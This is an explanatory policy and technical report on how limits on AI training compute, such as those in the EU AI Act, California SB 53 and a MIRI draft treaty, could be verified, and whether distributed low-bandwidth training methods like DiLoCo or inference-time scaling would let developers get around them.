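# Decentralized Training, Inference-Time Scaling and the Verification of Limits on AI Training

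## What would a limit on AI training measure, and how could it be checked?

A limit on AI training is a rule that imposes a duty or prohibition on any training run above a set amount of computation. The European Union and California have laws that use such a threshold. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide ban on large runs. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes powerful AI built under present conditions would most likely kill everyone.

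A ban like this is of little use unless its members can tell how much training the others are doing, and there are two objections to the claim that they can. The first is that a developer could spread a training run over many small sites connected by ordinary internet links. The second is that a developer could move computation out of the counted run, into later training or into the reasoning a model does when someone uses it. The strength of each objection depends on exactly what the limit counts.

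### Pretraining, post-training and inference

A language model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, developers give the model text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have it predict each next token. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Over trillions of tokens, the model picks up grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning ability. A large model does not fit in the memory of one chip, so developers divide its parameters among many. In a big run, hundreds or thousands of chips exchange results at every step for weeks or months, which is why training clusters have very fast links between chips.

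Post-training changes the parameters again. Developers may fine-tune the model on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions, or use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developers update the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Much of the difference between a raw text predictor and a chat assistant or coding agent comes from post-training.

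Inference is the use of a finished model. The parameters stay fixed while the model produces its answer one token at a time, and the chips need to communicate far less than in training. The MIRI draft defines a training run as any computation that optimizes a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The definition excludes computation that leaves the parameters unchanged, so a model that reasons for an hour over one problem adds nothing to its training total.

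### Why count computation?

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do. Nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they fall back on computation, which is fairly easy to define and which a developer has to plan in advance. MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier study on verification calls it a useful but imperfect proxy, on the ground that the most capable models tend to come from the largest runs. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a standard approximation gives the total for a run:

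C = 6ND

Training computation is roughly C ≈ 6ND, where C is measured in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many operations, which adds four more. Inference doesn't correct the parameters, so it takes only about two operations per parameter for each token.

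Meta's openly released model Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) puts its training computation at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Dividing that by six times the parameter count gives about 15.6 trillion training tokens. Meta trained the model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each rated at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% of that speed, the chips would have needed about 68 days to perform the same computation. An inspector could therefore estimate the total either from the parameters and tokens or from the chips and their running time. The two estimates should roughly agree, and a large gap between them calls for an explanation.

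Chips are also easier to monitor than the other inputs to AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that electricity has many other uses and that data and algorithms take up almost no space. AI chips are specialized and expensive, a frontier training run takes thousands of them, and very few firms can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates around 90% of the most advanced processors inside AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and two or three companies dominate production of the specialized memory that sits beside the processor. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has an emerging supply chain of its own, but they still judge production concentrated enough to monitor.

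A fixed cap on training computation limits capability less as algorithms improve. By one estimate, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, so after two years a run just under the cap could produce what had once taken nine times as much. A single invention can bring a larger gain. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have been worth a factor of seven. This is why the draft treaty restricts research on algorithms as well as training. Baker and colleagues conclude, more modestly, that counting chips cannot hold back a given capability indefinitely, and that verification is better suited to monitoring the most advanced AI while governments prepare defenses.

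### The thresholds

The laws now in force and the MIRI draft differ both in where they set the line and in what happens above it.

| Rule | Threshold | What applies above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP of training | Safety evaluations and adversarial testing of the model | In force; enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models began in August 2026 |
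| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP of training | Transparency and incident reporting, with penalties of up to $1 million | Passed in 2025; implementation under way |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10²² FLOP of training | Monitoring | Proposal |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10²³ FLOP of post-training | Ban | Proposal |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP of training | Ban | Proposal |
| MIRI draft treaty | Cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in computing speed or memory | Registration, and monitoring in a declared facility | Proposal |

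Rahman gives the European and Californian figures. The EU's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In California, practical questions were still unsettled in November 2026, such as which companies the law should cover and how much detail their safety frameworks need, according to Ziosi (2026) in *Trust but Verify*. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three states, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A federal reporting rule,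 also at 10²⁶ FLOP, lasted only from October 2023 to January 2025.

These laws put duties on companies that mostly operate in the open, but none of them caps training. A company that trains a model of Llama 3.1-405B's size must evaluate it under EU law but, going by computation alone, falls below the Californian threshold. The draft treaty would ban the same run, which used 38 times the computation it allows. It would also ban many smaller runs, such as that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, over three times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect current algorithms to become dangerous, leaving some room for progress that their research restrictions fail to prevent. They concede that there is no political will for the treaty today.

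The separate, lower limit on post-training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download the parameters of many of them. A treaty cannot stop people from running those copies, but it might stop them from greatly improving them. The draft therefore treats any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training and forbids it above 10²³ FLOP. For new models, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could grant exceptions, even for runs above the ban threshold, for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

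Unlike the other rows, the last row of the table limits the hardware a person may hold without telling anyone. The limit is sixteen H100-equivalents, meaning the computing speed of sixteen H100s. That many H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any individual would exceed the limit by accident. A cluster is also over the limit if its chips hold more than 1,280 GB of memory in total, the memory of sixteen H100s. Chips count as one networked cluster if they are "physically co-located", if the total bandwidth between separate machines is "greater than 25 Gbit/s", or if they "are networked to perform workloads together". Internet connections outside data centers are slower than 25 Gbit/s, but the third condition sets no minimum bandwidth. Read literally, it covers chips on different continents joined by home broadband, if they are working on the same model. The limit would then still apply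 to a training run spread over small sites, but it would be difficult to find out that the sites belong together.

A cluster at the sixteen-chip limit would take years to reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s have a combined rated speed of 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At 40% utilization they run at 6.3 × 10¹⁵ and need 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or five years, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume 50% utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chips' speed. On either estimate, one cluster poses little risk of a forbidden run, although it could pass the 10²² monitoring line within a few weeks, which they accept. A hundred such clusters working on one model would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in eighteen days, even at the slower rate, if joining them caused no slowdown. It does cause some, and the first objection depends largely on how much.

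### Declared uses, undeclared uses and hidden chips

To show that it obeyed a cap, a state has to prove that something did not happen, which is harder than proving that something did. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organization RAND, divide the problem into parts that an inspector can work on separately. Owners of large amounts of AI hardware first declare what chips they have and what they use them for. The inspector then has to establish that the declared work took place as described and that it complies with the rules, which for a cap on training mostly means adding up FLOP. The inspector also has to check whether the known chips did any undeclared work. Finally, the inspector needs grounds to believe that no one holds a large undeclared stock of chips, and Baker and colleagues expressly include big decentralized collections as well as secret data centers.

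If all of this holds, no large violation can have occurred. If one part is weak, a cheat will exploit it, so the chance of catching a violation is about as good as the weakest check. Small violations in several places could also add up to a large one, so they suggest building a margin of safety into the thresholds. Their framework concerns thousands of chips running for months, a much larger scale than the treaty's threshold of sixteen chips.

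Compute accounting relies on the fact that known chips can do only so much work in a month. The inspector checks that declared, permitted work explains all of it. At a large site, the margin of error must be small. A data center with 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization performs about 10²⁶ FLOP in thirty days, so if one percent of that is unexplained, it is enough for a training run at the treaty's ban, 10²⁴ FLOP. At a site with 1,000 of these chips, one percent would take more than eight years to add up to the same amount.

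Shavit (2023) worked out an early version of the idea in detail, without using the term, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) In this scheme, firmware on each chip saves a copy of the piece of the model in the chip's memory at random moments and stores a short digital fingerprint of it. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, which includes the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the parameters. When inspectors find a fingerprint, the owner must produce a transcript that would have led to exactly the parameters it was made from. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original and would expose trade secrets, so Shavit proposes partial checks on concealed data, and lists designing reliable ones as an open problem.

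Inspectors need not visit every chip. Let q be the chance that a chip picked at random took part in a forbidden run and still carries a fingerprint from it. The chance that s picks all miss is (1 − q)ˢ, so to catch the run with probability p the inspectors need to sample

s ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

chips while the run lasts. Shavit's examples assume a 90% chance of detection, a run completed in thirty days and one saved copy per chip every ten days on average. For an owner of 100,000 H100s, a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP then calls for 771 inspected chips a year. The burden grows as the forbidden run shrinks, because a smaller run touches fewer chips. At the treaty's 10²⁴ the same formula gives roughly 7,600.

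For the whole world, Shavit assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching every training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year, or about 232 inspectors if each checked a thousand chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which does the comparable job for nuclear material, had 280 inspectors in 2021, which is encouraging for a threshold like Europe's. The MIRI threshold would require around 2,300 inspectors, and more as the number and speed of the world's chips increase. A government willing to ban such runs could presumably pay for that many, but the inspectorate would be much larger than the one Shavit had in mind.

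The design has gaps that money alone does not close. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific software, and Shavit knew of no simple way to tell such work from training, so some chips would have to stay exempt until someone finds one. Most of the equipment is not ready either. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the accounting with features built into chips, taps on the cables between them and power sensors, but judge that a determined state could probably get around all of these until much more research is done. Whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage could start sooner, but their results would be less certain. The MIRI draft names several tools, including re-running a sample of the declared work and capping the bandwidth between chips, but does not settle on one. Where no method gives enough assurance, the draft requires the operator to switch the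 chips off.

Accounting for listed chips doesn't cover those missing from the list. Shavit proposes tracking each chip from the factory onward, which works for new ones. For chips already sold, the MIRI draft gives states 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and bring it into a declared facility, with an updated register every 90 days after that and advance notice of any transfer. Some older chips would still be missed, and people can also train on ordinary gaming hardware, though less efficiently. Shavit accepts that inspectors could therefore reliably catch only training runs too large for the chips they don't know about.

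## What do the two objections claim?

### Spreading a run over many sites

An inspectorate that can catch only very large hidden runs might still be good enough if every dangerous run needs a large, conspicuous site. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, questioned that condition in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an October 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. He was writing about American rules, not a treaty. The US Commerce Department had proposed making data centers check the identity of customers who rent enough computing power to train a large model, and Ball expected the final rule to exempt anyone below a compute threshold. He argued that by publishing the threshold, officials would tell evaders how finely to divide a run, since each data center would see only a customer too small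 to check. Under a treaty like the MIRI draft, the divided run would still be a violation, so dividing it would only help the evader hide it.

Ball expected the methods to improve because nearly everyone in AI research wants them to. Large companies own data centers in many places and struggle to find enough electricity at any one of them. Most universities have a few hundred chips at best and would gain a lot from pooling them. American export controls force Chinese developers to get more out of the chips they own. If Ball is right about these incentives, an evader could adopt methods that law-abiding developers had developed for their own reasons.

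He also expects that if governments treat AI as something they can control by default, they will drive much of its development out of sight and end up with less control than before. He compares this to the war on drugs but gives no evidence from AI itself. This argument seems weaker than his other two, because frontier training depends on specialized chips from very few suppliers.

Ball thought it far from obvious that anyone could ever carry out the evasion he described. He said it was unclear whether a training run could span data centers belonging to different companies or mix different kinds of chips, how many sites it could use, and how far apart they could be. The extreme case, which he considered unlikely, would resemble Folding@Home, where volunteers lend their computers' spare capacity to simulate proteins.

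By the following summer, some of these doubts looked less serious. OpenAI had trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers, and startups had trained models with about ten billion parameters on chips on different continents. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, argue that policymakers should distinguish these two cases. They call a run "distributed" if one organization coordinates distant sites, as OpenAI did, and "decentralized" if a community contributes the hardware and nobody is in central control. Ball's "decentralized training" covers both, and it is simplest to treat the community version as a special case of distributed training with many independent owners. The difference matters for a treaty. A government that wanted to cheat would presumably control the whole operation itself, since volunteers might reveal it. A project that recruits volunteers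 openly is much easier to notice but may be harder to stop.

Kryś and colleagues see several ways the new methods could undermine governance. One is Ball's scenario, "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a run into smaller workloads so that none reaches a threshold. They think authorities might detect this from patterns of communication, but only if rival cloud companies share information. They also think work on customer checks and monitoring is moving too slowly. Large training runs would then become less visible to governments, which have so far been able to rely on the size of the data centers involved.

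Another risk is proliferation. If many small owners can pool their hardware, more groups can develop advanced models, and capabilities can spread without a large company choosing to release a model. The last risk is that authorities could lose the ability to stop a training run. They can order a company to stop training a model in its own data center, but in a fully peer-to-peer network, the machines would organize the work among themselves and the run would continue when some of them dropped out. No training project had reached that point by mid-2025, although several startups were aiming for it.

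Computation still matters despite these risks. Kryś and colleagues stress that the new methods change where developers can do the computation without reducing how much they need. They expect the companies with the most chips to stay ahead, partly because those companies can adopt any useful method that a decentralized project invents. They are unsure how likely anyone is to attempt compute structuring.

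### Is there anything separate to govern?

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes a broader objection in *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024). He rejects "AI" as a label for something that governments could regulate. He sees what people call AI as a set of applications of one worldwide system of computing devices, networks, data and software. Governing it would therefore require control over chips, cloud companies, data, software and the internet all at once. No state has authority over that whole system, and trying to create such authority would concentrate power so much that Mueller thinks it could backfire on the people asking for it.

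The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), written by his research group, applies this reasoning to a pause and quotes an earlier journal article by the group. It argues that a moratorium would need the compliance of every government and every firm in the computer industry. The major powers would not trust each other enough to stop, and would not want foreign inspectors to see their most advanced hardware and software. Even if inspectors could reliably detect violations, nobody could force a large, determined state to comply. A moratorium that did work would involve "systematic surveillance and control" of computing worldwide.

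Only the claim about surveillance is an objection to verification. The point about powerful states would hold even if detection were perfect, and it applies to nuclear weapons too. The claim about surveillance assumes that inspectors would have to watch computing in general, but the MIRI draft covers only clusters of AI chips above a certain size. Mueller's argument would be much stronger if developers could do dangerous training on ordinary computers, or on AI chips in clusters below that size.

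The group was responding to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue that the world should have the option of a pause. They write that Anthropic would expect to slow down or stop for a while if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But they acknowledge that verification would be hard. Training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", the inputs have many other uses, and a developer who secretly continued could take the lead. Even detecting violations, which they call a lower standard than verifying compliance, is harder than with other technologies. They think verification is possible in principle, and cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites. However, such arrangements took decades to build, and they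 don't expect to have that long with AI.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* treats the history of arms control as an inadequate model for AI. The technology analyst Rob Enderle told SiliconANGLE (2026) that decentralized computing, private data centers and research on algorithms are far harder to track than "something physical, like nuclear facilities". This overstates the contrast, because data centers and their chips are also physical. His argument is stronger for algorithms, which leave almost nothing for an inspector to find.

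### Getting more from a small training run

Ball had made the inference objection a few weeks before his essay on decentralized training, when OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. He repeated it in December 2024 in Hyperdimensional's *Thresholds*. He argued that most rules aimed at models rest on two assumptions: that developers can make a model much more capable only by making it bigger, and that the computation used in training determines what the model can do. He thought o1 had disproved the first and complicated the second.

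Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) gave a fuller version of this objection in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Their test case is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but which the governor vetoed in 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small version of its o1 model, would almost certainly not have been covered, although it outperformed many larger frontier models at mathematics and coding. The o1 models also do better on many tasks when they have longer to think, so training compute alone no longer determines how capable a model will be in use. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected inference to contribute about as much as training to the capabilities of frontier models, at least for now.

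Ball and Ramakrishnan add that training computation itself has become harder to count. When legislators first considered thresholds, the standard view was that pretraining took about 99% of a model's training computation. By mid-2025, industry observers put post-training's share at 10 to 20%, and many expected it to grow. Developers also often use one model to generate training data for another, which raises the question of whether the computation that produced the data should count. Similar questions arise when a developer restarts a failed run from a saved copy, or when a model keeps learning after its release. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that these questions have answers, but they object that each has many possible answers and that companies would have an incentive to exploit the differences to stay below the threshold.

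The MIRI draft's definition of a training run partly settles this. Under that definition, the limit covers continued learning after release but, on a literal reading, not generating data.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than models, for example by covering every company whose yearly spending on AI research passes a set amount. That may suit a legislature that can demand a company's accounts. States that distrust each other would find it harder to agree on what a rival's companies had spent, and would probably still want to inspect chips.

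Some people working on treaties concede much of the inference objection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concentrates on pretraining, but grants that substantial danger will likely come from post-training or inference on models that already exist. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), likewise warns that computation at the time of use could make a model trained below a threshold as capable as those trained above it. Distributed training is a way to break a limit without getting caught, whereas a developer who relies on inference can obey the limit and still get some of the capability it was meant to prevent.

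### What each objection has to establish

To defeat a treaty, either route has to work technically, reach dangerous capability at a cost someone will bear, and go undetected for long enough to matter.

The technical claim about distributed training is that sites joined by slow links can train one large model about as well as a single data center can. The claim about inference is that a model's answers keep improving as it reasons for longer, instead of leveling off after early gains.

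Success with a small model does not settle how much evasion costs. A distributed run wastes some of its computation, so an evader needs more chips than an honest developer would. Rahman finds that developers could exceed the proposed limits this way at a higher cost, but that chip registries, whistleblowers and inspections would together make such runs possible to monitor again. With inference, the user needs the extra computation again for every task. If a small model needs a thousand times the usual computation to match a large one, a government might gladly fund that for a single important problem but be unable to fund it for a million routine ones. Whether the treaty has failed then depends on which of these uses is the dangerous one.

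Time matters because a secret operation risks discovery for as long as it lasts. Suppose the authorities have a 5% chance each month of finding a given hidden run. A six-month run would have a 74% chance of finishing unnoticed, and a two-year run only 29%. An evader who uses fewer chips to be less conspicuous has to hide the run for longer. Inference does not need to be secret under a treaty that limits only training. If the treaty also limited inference, the developer would have to hide a great deal of computation for as long as the model was in use.

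The arguments so far fall well short of establishing all this. Ball left the technical question open, and Kryś and colleagues did not estimate how large a decentralized run could become. On inference, Ball and Ramakrishnan show that training computation is an imperfect measure of capability, which is a problem for a law that sorts models by risk. To show that a ban on large training runs would achieve little, they would also need evidence that models below the limit can become dangerous through longer reasoning.

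### How good does verification have to be?

What it takes to establish each objection also depends on what treaty members expect from verification. The strictest standard is that no violation could go undetected. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) come close to this standard in *How to Catch a GPU*. They hold that any hardware capable of violating an agreement must be under control, and that the search for hidden hardware succeeds only when no facility above the threshold remains unknown. They expect this search to be the first part of enforcement to fail as thresholds are lowered, because smaller sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings and there are more buildings to check. Distributed training makes the task harder still, since undetected chips can together break the limit even if no single site exceeds it.

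States may demand stronger assurance of compliance than inspectors do. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that a freeze on AI "fails the moment one suspects defection". If so, an opponent of the freeze only needs to describe a plausible way to cheat, a test that few arms-control agreements would survive.

American negotiators defended the INF Treaty by a more forgiving standard, effective verification. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, told the Senate in 1988 that under this standard the United States had to be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) takes a similar approach. Its standard safeguards agreement calls for timely detection when a state diverts "significant quantities" of nuclear material,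 which the agency sets at eight kilograms for plutonium.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) recommends the IAEA's approach for AI chips. Monitoring equipment need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. But Ansari finds that the devices most needed for a treaty, such as meters built into chips, are also the least developed. He cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to get into enough chips.

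Effective verification also requires deciding which violations are significant, which is harder for AI than for missiles. A few hidden missiles would hardly have changed the balance between two states with thousands of warheads, but a single hidden training run might produce a model that its owner could copy at will. This is another reason to set the limit well below the level at which models become dangerous. If danger begins at 10²⁶ FLOP and the limit is 10²⁴, inspectors could miss a run at twice the limit without disaster, as long as they caught anything approaching a hundred times the limit.

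Algorithmic progress would shrink that margin. At the rate given earlier, a factor of three each year, a hundredfold margin would last a little over four years. If longer reasoning at the time of use also had the same effect as ten times more training computation, the margin would last about two years.

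## How can one model be trained at sites joined by slow links?

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Thousands of chips can train one model together because a batch of training text can be split among them. In the standard method, data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and takes its own share of the batch. From that share it computes a gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the shift to each parameter that would reduce the error. The groups average their gradients, and each applies the average to its copy. The copies therefore stay identical, and the result is the same as if one machine had processed the whole batch.

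Averaging the gradients is the part of training that requires fast links. A gradient contains as many numbers as the model has parameters, and no group can start the next step until it has the average. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a gradient stored at 16 bits per parameter takes up 1.6 × 10¹² bits. A 400 Gbit/s link, of the kind that joins servers in a data center, can send it in 4 seconds. A 100 Mbit/s internet connection takes 16,000 seconds, or 4.4 hours. Averaging requires up to twice this traffic, because each site must send its own gradient and receive the combined one.

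The computation between exchanges is short by comparison. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, estimate that one step takes 0.8 seconds for a 10-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds for a 405-billion-parameter model. If a step of the 100-billion-parameter model takes ten seconds, chips on the slow connection would compute for ten seconds and then wait for over four hours.

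Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) applies the same kind of calculation to DeepSeek-V3 and gets about 5,000 years. It assumes a typical home upload speed of 60 Mbit/s, 32 bits for each of the model's 671 billion parameters, and traffic both ways. One exchange then takes about eight days, and the run had about 235,000 steps. To finish within a year, the sites would have to cut their traffic by a factor of more than 5,000, even if the computation took no time.

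### Working alone for hundreds of steps

Sites can cut their traffic by exchanging less often or by sending less each time. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, took the route of exchanging less often. They work at Google DeepMind, and the name stands for distributed low-communication training. Their method builds on federated averaging, which other researchers had developed to train models on people's phones while leaving the data there. One round of DiLoCo goes as follows:

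1. Every site starts with the same parameters.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a set number of steps, on its own share of the data. It uses AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models (an optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the parameters). The copies gradually drift apart.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference is a single number per parameter that captures the net effect of all those steps.
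4. The sites average their differences.
5. A second, "outer" optimizer uses the average to update the parameters from the start of the round. Every site receives the result and begins the next round from it.

With k sites, θ for the parameters at the start of the round and θᵢ for those of site i at the end, the averaged difference is

Δ = (1/k) · Σ (θ − θᵢ)

If the outer optimizer simply subtracted Δ from θ, the new parameters would be the plain average of all the copies, as in federated averaging. Douillard and colleagues found that this performed poorly. They got the best results with Nesterov momentum, which in its standard form and with their settings is

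m ← 0.9m + Δ

θ ← θ − 0.7(Δ + 0.9m)

Here m is a running total of past averages, each of which loses a tenth of its weight every round. It moves the model further in directions that persist from round to round, while movements that reverse mostly cancel.

The main test used a small model with 150 million parameters. The researchers trained one copy for 24,000 steps, then gave copies to eight workers, each representing one site, which trained them for another 64,000 steps and exchanged updates every 500 steps. The researchers made the test harder by giving each worker a different kind of text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. The times in this table exclude the time spent exchanging updates.

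| Training after the first 24,000 steps | Computation | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Eight workers, data parallelism | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| Eight workers, DiLoCo | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One worker, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo produced a better model than data parallelism did, with the same amount of computation and 500 times less traffic. A single worker doing the same amount of computation in sequence took longer but produced an even better model. Douillard and colleagues acknowledge that DiLoCo uses computation and data less efficiently than that longer run.

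The method still worked well when communication was infrequent or unreliable. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%, and randomly discarding half of all updates raised it by 2.1%. However, the largest model tested had 400 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of the leading models at the time, and the researchers said the results might not carry over to larger models.

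### Compressing the updates

Each DiLoCo exchange is as large as an exchange in ordinary training, so the 500-fold saving comes entirely from making exchanges rarer. For the 100-billion-parameter model on a 100 Mbit/s connection, this isn't enough. The sites would compute for 5,000 seconds and then spend 16,000 seconds sending their updates. They also need to make the updates smaller. This table shows what each measure achieves, alone and combined, if the chips wait during the exchange:

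| Method | Traffic, compared with 16-bit exchange at every step | Computing between exchanges | Sending | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step | 1 | 10 s | 16,000 s | 0.06% |
| Hundredfold compression only | 1/100 | 10 s | 160 s | 6% |
| 500 local steps only | 1/500 | 5,000 s | 16,000 s | 24% |
| Both | 1/50,000 | 5,000 s | 160 s | 97% |

Counting traffic in both directions would lower the last figure to 94%, so the chips would still be busy nearly all the time.

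There are two main ways to compress an update. Quantization uses fewer bits for each number. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. Sending one number in 25 at 4 bits each, instead of every number at 16 bits, would make the update a hundred times smaller, not counting the bits needed to indicate which numbers were sent.

Both methods discard information, and error feedback recovers much of it. Each site records what it left out and adds that to its next update, so the omitted changes are sent later. Suppose a parameter should move by 0.3 each round, but the site can send only whole units and rounds down. It sends nothing for three rounds, while the total builds to 0.9, then sends 1 in the fourth and carries 0.2 forward.

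How far compression can go seems to depend a lot on the scheme. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026) tried simple quantization on a two-billion-parameter model. Going from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by just 0.09%. At 2 bits the loss rose by 32%, and at 1 bit by 83%, which ruined the model. Yet Rahman reports 146-fold compression with negligible loss of quality for Covenant-72B, a model trained over the internet with sparse updates and error feedback. The hundredfold figure in the example is therefore realistic, although there is much less evidence for it than for 4-bit quantization.

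Claims about savings also need a stated baseline. A 4-bit update is a quarter of the size of a 16-bit one but an eighth of the size of a 32-bit one, so the choice of baseline can double the compression ratio reported for the same method.

### Exchanging in the background

Chips sit idle if they have to wait for an exchange, even a compressed one. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, removed most of this waiting. They divide the model into fragments of a few layers each and exchange the fragments in turn, which spreads the traffic over time. The chips keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the combined version arrives a few steps later, each site merges it into its own copy. The sites send their updates at 4 bits per parameter.

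In their largest comparison, the researchers trained a billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens, using two copies that exchanged each fragment every hundred steps. Data parallelism moved 4,418 terabytes between the copies, and Streaming DiLoCo moved 11. Exchanging data less often reduced the traffic by a factor of 100, and using shorter numbers reduced it by another factor of four. The two models had the same loss. With an unlimited connection, either run would have taken 6.75 hours. They calculate that at 1 Gbit/s, data parallelism would have taken 1,097 hours and Streaming DiLoCo 8.75.

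In simulations of models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, Streaming DiLoCo needed between 1 and 5 Gbit/s to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, while data parallelism needed 100 to 300 Gbit/s. The requirement barely grew with model size because a larger model also takes longer to compute each step, which leaves more time for exchanging data. Even 5 Gbit/s is well below the 25 Gbit/s in the MIRI draft's definition of a cluster.

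A site can hide an exchange by training while it runs, but only if the exchange is short. Douillard and colleagues advise a delay of at most five steps, because longer delays save little time and gradually reduce the model's quality. Their simulated model with 100 billion parameters has 108 layers, split into 36 fragments of three layers each. Over a home connection of 100 Mbit/s, sending one fragment uncompressed at 16 bits per parameter would take about 444 seconds, or 44 steps of ten seconds, so the exchange can be hidden only with strong compression. Hundredfold compression cuts the time to 4.4 seconds, less than one step.

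*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It reimplemented the overlap between training and exchange without the fragments, and training a model with 1.5 billion parameters broke down after about 900 steps, or about 500 with the original paper's settings. It concludes that fragments are crucial for coping with outdated updates. At the low bandwidths it targets, overlap also saved hardly any time, because five steps of computation cover only a small part of a long exchange.

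### Why delay matters less than bandwidth

Bandwidth determines how much data a link carries per second. Delay, or latency, is how long a signal takes to get there, perhaps a tenth of a second between continents. Charles and colleagues give the minimum time for one exchange as

T = (2S/W)(1 − 1/R) + ε

where S is the size of the update in bits, W the bandwidth, R the number of machines taking part and ε the delay. For the compressed update in the example, S is 1.6 × 10¹⁰ bits. With many sites at 100 Mbit/s, the first term is about 320 seconds. A delay of a tenth of a second adds 0.1. Making the delay ten times worse would add less than a second to the exchange, while halving the bandwidth would add more than five minutes. And with 500 local steps, the sites exchange only once every 83 minutes or so.

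Delay matters a lot inside a data center because chips that share the work of a single layer exchange results many times within each step. DiLoCo keeps that traffic inside each site and sends only large, infrequent updates over the slow links. Rahman finds that a delay of 100 milliseconds has no significant effect on these updates. The formula is a best case because it counts the delay only once, and a scheme that passes data from site to site around a long ring would add the delay at every hop. Even so, a regulator can't rely much on distance alone, because sites on different continents can work together almost as well as sites in the same city if their connections have the same bandwidth.

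### Models too large for one site

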